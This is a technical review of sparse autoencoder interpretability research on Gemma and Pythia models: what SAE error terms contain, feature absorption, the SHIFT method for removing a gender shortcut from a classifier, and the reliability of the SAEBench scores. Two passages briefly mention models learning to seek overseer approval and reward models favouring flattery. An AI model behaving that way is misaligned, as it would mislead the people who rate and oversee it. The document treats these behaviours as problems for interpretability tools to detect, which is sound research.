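In *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?*, a forum post of preliminary results, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) investigated what the residual-stream errors do. They tested Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries on agreement across a relative clause. They scored nodes by attribution patching, and for residual error nodes these scores correlated almost perfectly with those from exact patching.

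They first had to fix their faithfulness measure. They computed faithfulness separately for each prompt, and some scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1, mostly on prompts where the full model gave the right and wrong verbs similar probabilities. If the full model scores 0.6 and the ablated model 0.5, for example, a circuit that scores 1.5 has a faithfulness of 10. So they kept only prompts on which the full model's metric was above 4, meaning that it gave the right verb at least 55 times the probability of the wrong one. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts.

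On these, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the others, which the average does not show. Marks and colleagues average the metric over prompts before dividing. This avoids most of the trouble with outliers, but it can obscure the same split.

Kutsyk and colleagues next looked at the error nodes in the Gemma circuit that Marks and colleagues published. At the last word of the clause, the errors have large effects up to about layer 17. The layer 17 error feeds a "plural subject" feature in layer 18, and after that the errors' effects drop sharply. They guessed that the errors hold half-finished versions of features that the model computes over several layers, an idea known as cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on one layer might capture such a feature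 only once it is complete.

If so, the errors should matter only because later features depend on them, and restoring those features should repair the damage. To test this, Kutsyk and colleagues mean-ablated the residual errors at the last word in every layer except the final two, then reset the highest-scoring features in a range of layers to their values in the normal model.

| Features restored at the last word | Faithfulness |
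|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The "plural subject" feature in layer 18 | no improvement |
| Top 25, up to layer 18 | up to 0.6 |
| Top 25, up to layer 19 | roughly 0.75 to 0.9 |
| As few as 3, up to layer 21 | about 1 |

The ranges began at layer 16, though leaving out layers 16 and 17 made little difference. The simplest version of the guess was wrong because no single feature accounts for the effect, but a small group of features in layers 18 to 21 can make up for nearly all the ablated errors. When Kutsyk and colleagues also ablated the last layer's error, no set of restored features compensated for it.

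I'd be careful with the bottom row.

The restored values come from a run on the intact model, so they already encode whether the subject is plural. Inserting them at layer 21, shortly before the output, could make up for almost any earlier damage to the model. The result suggests that the errors affect the output mainly through these features, but it provides little evidence about what the errors contain.

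To locate the damage more closely, Kutsyk and colleagues ablated the errors in four consecutive layers at a time, without restoring anything. The errors in layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and windows that began at layer 18 or later had very little effect. Ablating the errors in all eight layers from 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. In the early and middle layers, ablating errors did more damage than ablating features with a similar total score.

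These results could have explanations other than cross-layer superposition. The errors could contain ordinary features that the dictionaries never learned, but Kutsyk and colleagues think it would be odd for about twelve dictionaries in a row to miss the same features on such a common task. The errors could also contain leftovers of older, redundant mechanisms, but then removing them should do less harm than it does. To test their own explanation, they tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features span several layers, but had to give up because many of its features never became active.

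A commenter on the post suggested a more mundane explanation. A reconstruction without its error may be unlike any activation that the later layers received in training. The MLPs that normally compute the "plural subject" feature would then fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the error held no information about the subject. One of the authors replied that patching in an error node from the other sentence, with nothing else changed, pushes the model towards the other verb. The error must therefore differ between singular and plural subjects in a way that the model uses. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection but thought both effects could be at work.

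Kutsyk and colleagues also tried to read the errors directly, using linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations). They suspected that the errors hold combinations of simpler features. Their data were statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine", and one combination was whether either Alice is the speaker or the statement is true, but not both. At first, probes found such combinations more easily in the errors than in the reconstructions, but they also found the simple properties more easily there, which the hypothesis does not predict. On a wider set of tasks, switching from the AdamW optimiser to ordinary logistic regression improved the probes everywhere, and probes on the full residual stream did better than probes on the errors. The errors' early advantage was probably an artefact of badly tuned training.

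### What the errors are made of

The commenter's objection depends on how much a bare reconstruction disturbs the model. Wes Gurnee measured this in 2024 for GPT-2 small. He replaced residual-stream activations with their reconstructions and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the originals using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As a control, he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves. For attention dictionaries, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to lie in exactly the directions to which the model is sensitive.

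*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that most of the gap came from the control. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a uniformly random direction does not reflect this. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance. These moves changed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did. The match was nearly exact in layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

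So the errors are about as harmful as any realistic disturbance of the same size. Dropping dozens of them at once could still break a model, even if none held anything relevant to the task.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of the error is a linear function of the activation. If a dictionary has no feature for some direction $w$, and $w$ is orthogonal to all the features it does have, the error contains $(w \cdot x)\,w$, which is linear in $x$. Other errors are nonlinear. For example, if an encoder outputs zero for a feature whenever its strength is below 0.5, the error equals the feature's contribution below that threshold and is zero above it, which no linear map can reproduce.

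Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps to predict a dictionary's error from the activation, using dictionaries from two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The maps predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. The squared length of the error was more predictable, at 70% to 95%. Wider dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as narrower ones.

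In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 shrank the linear part of the error and left the nonlinear part about the same. Engels and colleagues infer that features not yet learned are mostly in the linear part. As a check, they trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part did modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

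Another version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes in its abstract that some of the error is "introduced error", created by the SAE itself. The error is the activation minus the reconstruction, so anything the dictionary wrongly adds appears in the error node with its sign reversed. An error node can therefore have a large effect in a circuit because it cancels one of the dictionary's mistakes.

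The commenter on the agreement study suggested using this split to settle the question, by restoring only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the errors and seeing which brings back the right verb. If the nonlinear part did, the errors would mainly be keeping later layers' inputs close to what they usually receive. If the linear part did, missed or half-finished features would be more likely.

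Attempts to shrink the error have had limited success. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best features, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. They could also predict 6% to 10% of a layer's total error from the dictionaries of the components just before it, so earlier features would explain only a small part of an error node.

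### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Even a dictionary with no error at all can have the wrong features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that lie along a single direction $v$. Take two unit vectors, one tilted from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ towards some other direction and the other tilted by the same angle the opposite way:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

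For positive $a$, the two features reconstruct the activation exactly at any angle. At 60 degrees, each has an activation of $a$. If a researcher ablates one, the remaining vector is a distance of $a$ from the true activation, which is the same error as ablating both. Each feature would look important in a circuit, though neither is the direction that the model uses.

Training can favour wrong features too. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares SAEs with the true dictionary on artificial data, where the true features are known. When L0 is lower than the true number of active features, a trained SAE reconstructs the data better than the true dictionary by mixing several features into one. Nobody knows the true number for Gemma, so the usual L0 of about 100 could be too low. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in simple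 artificial data but recovered almost none of the true features, with one finding only 3 of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the true features in that data, but only 43% in more realistic data.

Feature absorption is the version of this problem that most directly affects circuits. Suppose the model represents "elephant" as the sum of two orthogonal unit vectors, one for "starts with E" and one for the rest of the word's meaning. A dictionary with a separate feature for each vector needs two active features, with a total activation of 2. A dictionary can also learn one "elephant" feature that points along the sum, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and leave the "starts with E" feature off for this word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty is lower. The "starts with E" feature then fails to activate on "elephant", which a person is unlikely to notice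 by reading the texts that activate it most.

Absorption leaves a general feature that seems to cover every case but misses some. It differs from feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, spreading a behaviour over more nodes, each with a smaller average effect. Neither absorption nor splitting necessarily shows up in the error term.

When researchers average scores over prompts, a feature that matters for only one word can fall below the threshold for inclusion in the circuit. Suppose this happens to an "elephant" feature that has absorbed the information that the word starts with E. The circuit then contains only the general "starts with E" feature, which doesn't fire on "elephant", so nothing in the circuit represents the first letter on those prompts.

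### Words that start with E

An experiment on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model shows how often a circuit might miss the most important feature in this way. The prompts give a few examples of words and their first letters and end with a line such as "Elephant has the first letter:". The right answer is always E, and the metric is the logit for E minus the average logit of the other 25 letters:

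$$m = \text{logit}_E - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{\ell \neq E} \text{logit}_\ell$$

The experimenters scored each feature in a single dictionary, for the residual stream of layer 5, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the metric. This is attribution patching with a patch value of zero. Two features had average scores over 5,000 prompts about ten times as high as any other feature's, so a small circuit for the task would consist of those two, with the rest ablated.

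On about 20% of the prompts, however, the feature with the highest score was neither of the two. One example was the token "Env". A circuit built from the averages would omit the strongest feature on those prompts. It would not necessarily get the answers wrong, because the two main features may still have contributed, but the experimenters did not run the reduced circuit to check.

The geometry doesn't fit absorption well, though absorption seems the obvious explanation. In the "elephant" example, the absorbing feature contains the "starts with E" direction, so the two have a cosine similarity of 0.71. In the experiment, the replacement feature had a similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of the failures. Nearly a quarter of all the features in the dictionary pass that low threshold, so the replacements were less similar to the main features than an arbitrary feature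 would be.

The researchers offer two other explanations. The replacements may be backups that promote E when the main features do not. Or there may be "absorption by attribution", in which a general feature stays active on a word but a different feature raises the logit for E in its place. They label this second idea speculative. Training favors ordinary absorption because turning off a general feature lowers the sparsity penalty, but shifting influence between two active features does not lower it.

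Choosing between these explanations requires measuring both the general features' activation and their effect on the metric for each failed prompt. If the features are inactive, ordinary absorption or a backup remains possible. If they are active but have little effect on the metric, the change is in attribution. The experiment defined failures by attribution alone, for one letter and one layer, so it shows that the strongest feature varies from word to word but not why. The agreement circuit that worked on only half its prompts could have the same problem. A researcher could check by scoring the features separately on the prompts where the circuit fails.

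## Biographies and gender: removing a shortcut from a classifier

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still have no practical use. A harder test is whether a person can read the circuit, decide which parts shouldn't be there, and improve the model by removing them. Marks and colleagues tried this on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses largely by their gender.

The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting either gender or profession. The labels provide no basis for choosing profession over gender, and more data of the same kind would not help. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so a classifier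 that relies on gender alone gets half of it wrong.

Nearly all earlier methods for removing shortcuts need labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. If the training data includes a few male nurses, for instance, an engineer could give those examples extra weight. For some problems, no such examples exist. If every X-ray of a sick patient came from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy patient from another, a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital. Marks and colleagues also have in mind language models trained on human feedback, where "the overseer approves of this" may predict the ratings exactly as well as "this is the desired behaviour".

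### SHIFT in four steps

Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), replaces the missing labels with a person's judgement:

1. Compute a feature circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Inspect every feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same training data with those features still ablated.

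Marks and colleagues run each biography through the language model, average one layer's residual stream over all the tokens, and fit a linear classifier, or probe, to these averages. They use layer 4 of Pythia-70M and layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B.

The circuit search is the one they used for agreement, except that they zero-ablate features instead of patching them and sum each feature's effects over all positions. The metric is the classifier's loss on the correct label:

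$$m = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

A feature gets a high score if removing it would raise the loss. On the training data, this is true of both gender and profession features, so the scores don't distinguish between them.

The person in step 2 does this by looking at the texts that most activate each feature and the output tokens it promotes. Marks and colleagues ablated a feature in Pythia's layer 3 attention that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature in the layer 2 residual stream that responds to "RN", "nurse" and other nursing words.

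They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. Many of the Pythia circuit's features detect gendered pronouns or names. Only a few carry information about profession, such as the nursing feature and another that responds to passages about science and academia.

### Results in Pythia and Gemma

Marks and colleagues report three accuracies on the balanced set, in percent. "Profession" is the share of correct answers. "Gender" is the share of answers that match what gender alone would predict, so 50 means gender no longer matters. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

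| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
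| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on balanced data, so its scores are roughly the best the other methods could reach. SHIFT with retraining scores within 3 points of the oracle on every measure in both models, even though it uses no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

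Some arithmetic makes the table easier to read. Let *a* be the average accuracy on the two groups that fit the stereotype (male professors and female nurses) and *b* the average accuracy on the other two. An answer matches gender if it is right for the first two groups or wrong for the others, so the profession accuracy *P* and gender accuracy *G* are

$$P = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + (100-b)}{2}$$

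which gives $a = P + G - 50$ and $b = P - G + 50$. For the original Pythia classifier, *a* is about 99 and *b* about 25. It is nearly perfect on the people who fit the stereotype and wrong about three quarters of the others. After SHIFT, before any retraining, *a* is about 93 and *b* about 85.

### Why Gemma needs retraining

The ablation did more damage in Gemma, where profession accuracy rose only from 67.7 to 76.0 and the worst group reached only 50.0. But *a* and *b* are now about 78 and 75, so gender hardly matters any more. Since the worst group is at 50, the other group in its pair must be close to 100. The two groups in a pair have different professions, so the classifier seems to favour one profession, for men and women alike.

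One would expect this if the ablation shifted the classifier's inputs but left its decision threshold unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier adds 3 points if the features indicate a woman and 1 point if they indicate nursing, then subtracts 2, and answers "nurse" if the total is positive. Ablating the gender features removes the 3 points. A nurse now scores 1 − 2 = −1 and a professor −2, so the classifier answers "professor" for everyone. The nursing feature still separates the two professions perfectly, but both scores are below the threshold. Retraining can move the threshold to a point between them.

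Marks and colleagues retrain only the linear classifier, using the same male professors and female nurses as before. Gender still predicts the training labels perfectly, so retraining could bring the shortcut back if the ablation left any trace of gender in the activations. But Gemma's gender accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.4%, while accuracy on its worst group rose from 50.0% to 92.9%.

The size of the improvement in Gemma depends partly on the choice of layer. Classifiers at many layers did equally well on the training data, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick the layer whose original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They disclose this as the one exception to their rule against using the balanced set. This choice doesn't affect how close SHIFT comes to the oracle at that layer, but the original classifier at a typical layer would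 have left SHIFT less to fix.

### Comparisons with other methods

Concept bottleneck probing is the most serious competitor. The experimenter lists 20 words related to the task, such as "nurse", "hospital", "triage", "professor", "tenure" and "dissertation", and computes a concept vector for each by taking the model's activation on the word and subtracting the average over all 20. The experimenter then trains a linear classifier using only each biography's cosine similarities to these vectors, so gender can influence the result only through those similarities.

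Like SHIFT, the concept bottleneck needs no counterexamples and no knowledge of the shortcut, and it doesn't need a dictionary either. In Gemma, the larger model, the bottleneck used a list of 20 words to close about 91% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the original classifier and the oracle. SHIFT with retraining closed nearly all of that gap, but without retraining it did far worse than the bottleneck. In Pythia, the bottleneck closed about 64% of the gap and SHIFT with retraining about 96%. The bottleneck also requires someone to name the concepts that the task depends on, which is easy for nursing but could be difficult for something like the quality of an argument.

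The random ablation removes the same number of features, picked at random, and changes almost nothing. This is a weak control because the Pythia dictionaries contain hundreds of thousands of features, nearly all of which are inactive on any given biography. A stricter control would ablate the entire circuit. In Gemma, the person's judgement spared only 3 of the 46 features from ablation, so the automatic search may account for most of the result, and ablating all 46 before retraining might have worked nearly as well.

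The two skylines choose what to ablate using the balanced set, which SHIFT is not allowed to use. The feature skyline ablates the 55 or 43 circuit features with the largest effects on gender accuracy. It was meant as an upper bound on how well human judgement could do, but in Pythia the features people chose gave a higher worst-group accuracy (76.0) than the skyline did (62.9). In Gemma, people's choices did somewhat worse than the skyline (50.0 versus 56.7).

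The neuron skyline ablates 55 or 43 neurons instead, and in Gemma it left worst-group accuracy at 5.6, lower than with no ablation. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons with the largest effects on gender also carry information about profession. They had planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron, for example, responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers. Matching the number of neurons to the number of features may also put neurons at a disadvantage, because accounting for the same share of the behaviour in the agreement task took many more neurons than features.

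### Would a list of words do?

Critics argue that the experiment is too easy a test of whether dictionary features are useful. Much of the information about gender in these biographies is in single words such as "she" and "his", so features that only recognise particular tokens might be enough.

The critics tested this in Pythia by dividing the 55 ablated features into two groups. Ten come from the embedding dictionary. An embedding depends only on the token, before any layer has processed the context, so these features can represent only which token is present. The other 45 come from later in the model. None of these runs includes retraining.

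| Features ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |

The ten embedding features do nearly all the work alone, and do it better than the other 45 together.

The critics then tried a method without a dictionary. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the male professors and female nurses. Using activations from layer 1, it reached a profession accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. Layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, gave only 86.5%. First names and words like "husband" were still in the text, and later layers may extract more of the gender information from them. With another model, a classifier trained on the averaged token embeddings,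 which come before any layers, got 92.7% after the same deletions. This is slightly more than the 89% of a classifier trained on unbiased data, though the critics note that they used only one random seed.

How much this matters depends on which claim about SHIFT is in question. Marks and colleagues presented it as a way to remove a shortcut without labels that expose it and "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". Deleting gendered words only works for someone who already knows that gender is the problem, so the critics' second test doesn't meet that standard. Their first test is more damaging. It suggests that a much simpler discovery step would have sufficed, though it doesn't show that SHIFT's fails. For example, one could rank the *tokens* by their effect on the classifier and read down the list, where "she" and "his" would probably be near the top.

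The original experiment didn't really test the claim about unknown shortcuts either, because the people who judged the features had built the dataset and knew that its shortcut was gender. A blind test would better show whether an annotator would recognise an unfamiliar shortcut from its features. The experiment does establish that the ablations were precise enough to remove most of the gender information and leave the profession information usable. The critics don't dispute that. They think SHIFT may well be a good method, but that Bias in Bios is a bad dataset for testing it.

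### Turning SHIFT into an automatic score

Reading dozens of features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of dictionaries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, turned SHIFT into two automatic scores.

The first is spurious correlation removal (SCR). It begins with the same kind of biased classifier, a linear probe trained on, say, male professors and female nurses. In place of the human judge, a second probe learns to predict gender, and the program ranks the dictionary's features by how much they contribute to that probe. It zero-ablates the top *n* features and measures how well the biased probe now predicts profession on balanced data:

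$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If ablating 20 features raises the accuracy from 60% to 74%, and the oracle probe reaches 95%, the score is 14/35 = 0.4.

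Karvonen and colleagues considered using a language model as the judge, but chose the probe because it takes fewer resources and avoids the language model's possible biases. Human and language-model checks confirmed that the features the probe selects are interpretable and match the intended concept. However, the second probe needs gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without. SCR therefore tests whether a dictionary keeps gender and profession in separate features, and whether a small number of features covers all of the gender information, but not whether anyone could find a shortcut.

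SCR is also narrower than SHIFT, which ablates features throughout the model and lets the effects carry through later layers. SCR edits a single dictionary's reconstruction, adds the error term back so that nothing else changes, and applies the probe directly to the result. This takes about six minutes per dictionary, after 22 minutes of setup. The tests use four pairs of professions, such as surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the product pairs, the shortcut is the review's sentiment.

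SCR requires data with two labels that can be made to coincide. The second score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), works without such labels. It uses data with several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and a separate probe for each class. The program ablates the features most important to one class and measures the accuracy of every probe. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses both scores, defines TPP as the average drop in accuracy for the targeted probes minus the average drop for the others. If ablating the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 2 points on average, the dentist class contributes 0.18 to the score.

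### What the scores show across dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality at once, did best on both scores at the usual levels of sparsity. It led the other designs on SCR by around 30% to 40%. It reconstructs activations slightly less well than some of them, so a researcher choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would not have picked it.

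Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 features lowered SCR for most designs but generally raised it for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting caused the decline. If a wide dictionary replaces one "female" feature with separate features for "she", women's names and family roles, ablating a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. The decline persisted for most designs when the researchers varied the number of ablated features, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that 20 features are a smaller share of a wide dictionary. With a wider dictionary, someone who runs SHIFT by hand would then have to read more features but would remove less of the concept.

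The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent professions and demographic categories too weakly for the test to work. If so, the results depend as much on the model as on the dictionaries.

A later audit casts doubt on these scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed several SAEs through training and found that, with 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued. Taken at face value, the scores would rank a barely trained dictionary above a finished one. With only 10 features ablated, SCR still fell for two of four SAEs. TPP was also very noisy. On one fixed dictionary with 50 features ablated, it averaged 0.094 over five random seeds, and Chanin calculates that two single-run scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

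Chanin also ran both tests on artificial activations, for which he knew the true features. He trained 35 SAEs and added a perfect dictionary built from the true features. With 10 features ablated, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to have higher SCR scores (a rank correlation of 0.65), but 11 of the 35 scored above the perfect dictionary. With 500 features ablated, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. TPP had no correlation with quality at 10 features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either score.

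One possible cause of SCR's trouble is the threshold problem that Gemma had. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* points out that the biased probe is not retrained after the ablation. In the invented example above, the original classifier labels every woman a nurse and every man a professor, so it gets half of the balanced set right. Removing the gender features perfectly makes it label everyone a professor, which is also right half the time. SCR would give this removal a score of zero, though retraining would show that it was perfect. Chanin did not test this explanation.

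Some comparisons in SAEBench remain credible after the audit. Karvonen and colleagues base their main results on 20 ablated features, closer to the setting in which SCR had some relation to quality, and the Matryoshka lead is large compared with the noise. Small differences between similar dictionaries are less reliable. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design on SCR with 10 features, each of three training seeds produced a different winner.

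### Harder shortcuts and simpler baselines

There is much less evidence about shortcuts that are not tied to particular words. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues, among others, applied similar methods to more complex data with promising results, but critics of the original experiment considered those settings fairly artificial too. The critics knew of no study that separated concepts that matter for safety, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it merely agrees with the user.

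Simpler methods often outperform SAEs on related tasks. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines do better on several of SAEBench's own tests. Chanin cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data. A Google DeepMind team reported a similar result on a safety-relevant task. None of these comparisons quite matches the biographies problem, where ordinary logistic regression is the method that learns the shortcut. But they suggest that any new application of SHIFT should include a comparison with a simpler method, such as a word filter or a concept bottleneck.

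The critics proposed two tests that would be harder to pass with a word filter. The first would use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception. The second would apply SHIFT to a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training, and ablate the features that make it score flattering answers higher. Flattery has no fixed vocabulary, so the annotator would have to find it in features that later layers compute from context.

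## Lists, ambiguous sentences and in-context tasks: other circuits built from SAE features

Marks and colleagues chose subject–verb agreement and the biography classifier in advance and built datasets to isolate each behaviour. This approach only works for behaviours that someone has already thought of, so they also ran their method on behaviours that a clustering program had found in ordinary text. Other researchers have applied the method to ambiguous sentences and to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt.

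### Behaviours found by clustering

To make the clusters, Marks and colleagues collected tokens in the Pile, a large text corpus, that Pythia-70M predicts correctly and with high confidence. They represented each prediction as a vector of the model's activations, the estimated effects of its components, or the gradients of its loss, and grouped predictions with similar vectors. They left out cases where the last token and the correct next token had appeared side by side earlier in the text, because the model can get those right by copying.

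This produced thousands of narrow behaviours, such as predicting commas in dates. For each one, the program computes a circuit from the same Pythia dictionaries as before. It uses zero ablation, sums effects over positions, and takes the model's loss on the next token as the metric.

In cluster 382, the next token continues a numbered list. For example, "4" follows "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". The model relies partly on copying, but copying alone can't produce "4" because "Chapter 4" has not appeared yet. Early features respond to particular number tokens, such as "3", and later ones respond to the same number in other forms, such as "iii" and "Three". Induction features, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it, then bring forward the "3" that came after the earlier "Chapter". Each induction feature works only for specific tokens, while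 the succession features, in the layer 3 attention output, increment many different numbers and letters. The two types combine in layer 5, where the most active residual-stream feature turns "3" into "4" in lists whose items all begin with the same string.

The node threshold for this circuit is 0.4, so the graph includes a feature only if zeroing it would cut the probability of the right token by roughly a third or more, according to the linear estimate. The labels don't explain why the model predicts "3" rather than "1" or "2", which had also followed "Chapter".

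Cluster 475 consists of predictions of "to" before an infinitive. The first features in its circuit detect verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require". The graph then divides into features that respond to words an infinitive can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and features that respond to an object that can come between the verb and the infinitive, as in "They asked us to". Both groups influence the output in layer 5 without fully merging. The threshold here is 0.25, which corresponds to cutting the probability of "to" by about a fifth.

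Each cluster's circuit contains two mechanisms, which someone who read only the cluster's texts could easily miss because the texts seem to show a single behaviour. The graph doesn't show whether both mechanisms work on the same sentence. Each score is an average over the cluster, so the graph would look the same if half the sentences used only one mechanism and half used only the other. Some division like this seems likely, since "They were excited" has no object for the second group to detect. Scoring the features on each sentence separately would show which mechanisms it uses.

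Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and circuits "an important open problem". They tested their subject-verb agreement circuits on held-out sentences and measured the circuits' faithfulness. Their accounts of the two clusters rely on estimated effects and labels, and they didn't check these accounts by intervening on the features. Most of the circuits in their online browser don't even have labels.

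### Sentences with two readings

A reader who has reached "After the politician signed the bill" will probably assume that the bill is what the politician signed. If the next word is "was", that reading fails, because "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. Psycholinguists use sentences like this, called garden-path sentences, to study whether people consider one reading at a time or several, and what they do when the first one fails. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies the same questions in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

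They used two types of sentence, with 24 examples of each, and used the next token to infer how the model read each sentence. For Pythia, they searched the same dictionaries with integrated gradients and zero ablation. Their metric was the difference in probability between the two candidate next tokens.

| | After the politician signed the bill | The guitarist knew the song |
|---|---|---|
| Next token if the noun is an object | , | . |
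| Next token if the noun is a subject | was | was |
| Reading that Pythia prefers | object | subject |
| Features in the Pythia circuit | 65 | 155 |
| Faithfulness | 3.48 | 0.20 |

A faithfulness of 3.48 means that the circuit favours the object reading far more strongly than the full model does. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that both scores show the circuits lack important features. Bringing faithfulness close to 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma. Some features in these circuits favour one reading and some favour the other, so a circuit that lacks some of the features on one side can easily overshoot. Hanna and Mueller's formula also computes the ratio for each sentence before averaging, so a few sentences on which the full model has almost no preference could have distorted the result.

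Hanna and Mueller labelled every feature in both circuits by hand. Most are in the embeddings or the first two layers and detect a single word. One responds only to "the" and affects the model's preference, even though that word should be neutral between the readings. The features that distinguish the readings are mostly in later layers. One in layer 4 responds to words that could end a subordinate clause ("bill" on the object reading, "signed" on the subject reading). Another in layer 4 responds to object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases. One in layer 3 responds to subjects of clauses like "the song was too long" in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". A few features have no clear interpretation.

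To check the labels, the researchers changed the features' activations and watched the output. In the "signed" sentences, they set the subject detectors to 2.0 (a high value) at the final noun and the object detectors to 0. They also set the end-of-clause detectors to 2.0 at the verb and 0 at the noun. This reversed Pythia's preference, making "was" more likely than the comma. In the "knew" sentences, they turned on the object detectors and turned off both the subject detectors and the features for verbs that introduce a clause. This reversed the preference in the other direction.

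Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Hanna and Mueller also turned random features on, which makes this a better control than the random ablation in the biography experiment, where most of the ablated features were already inactive. The labelled features can therefore control the reading, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they contribute at their normal strength. The low quality of the circuits suggests that other features contribute too.

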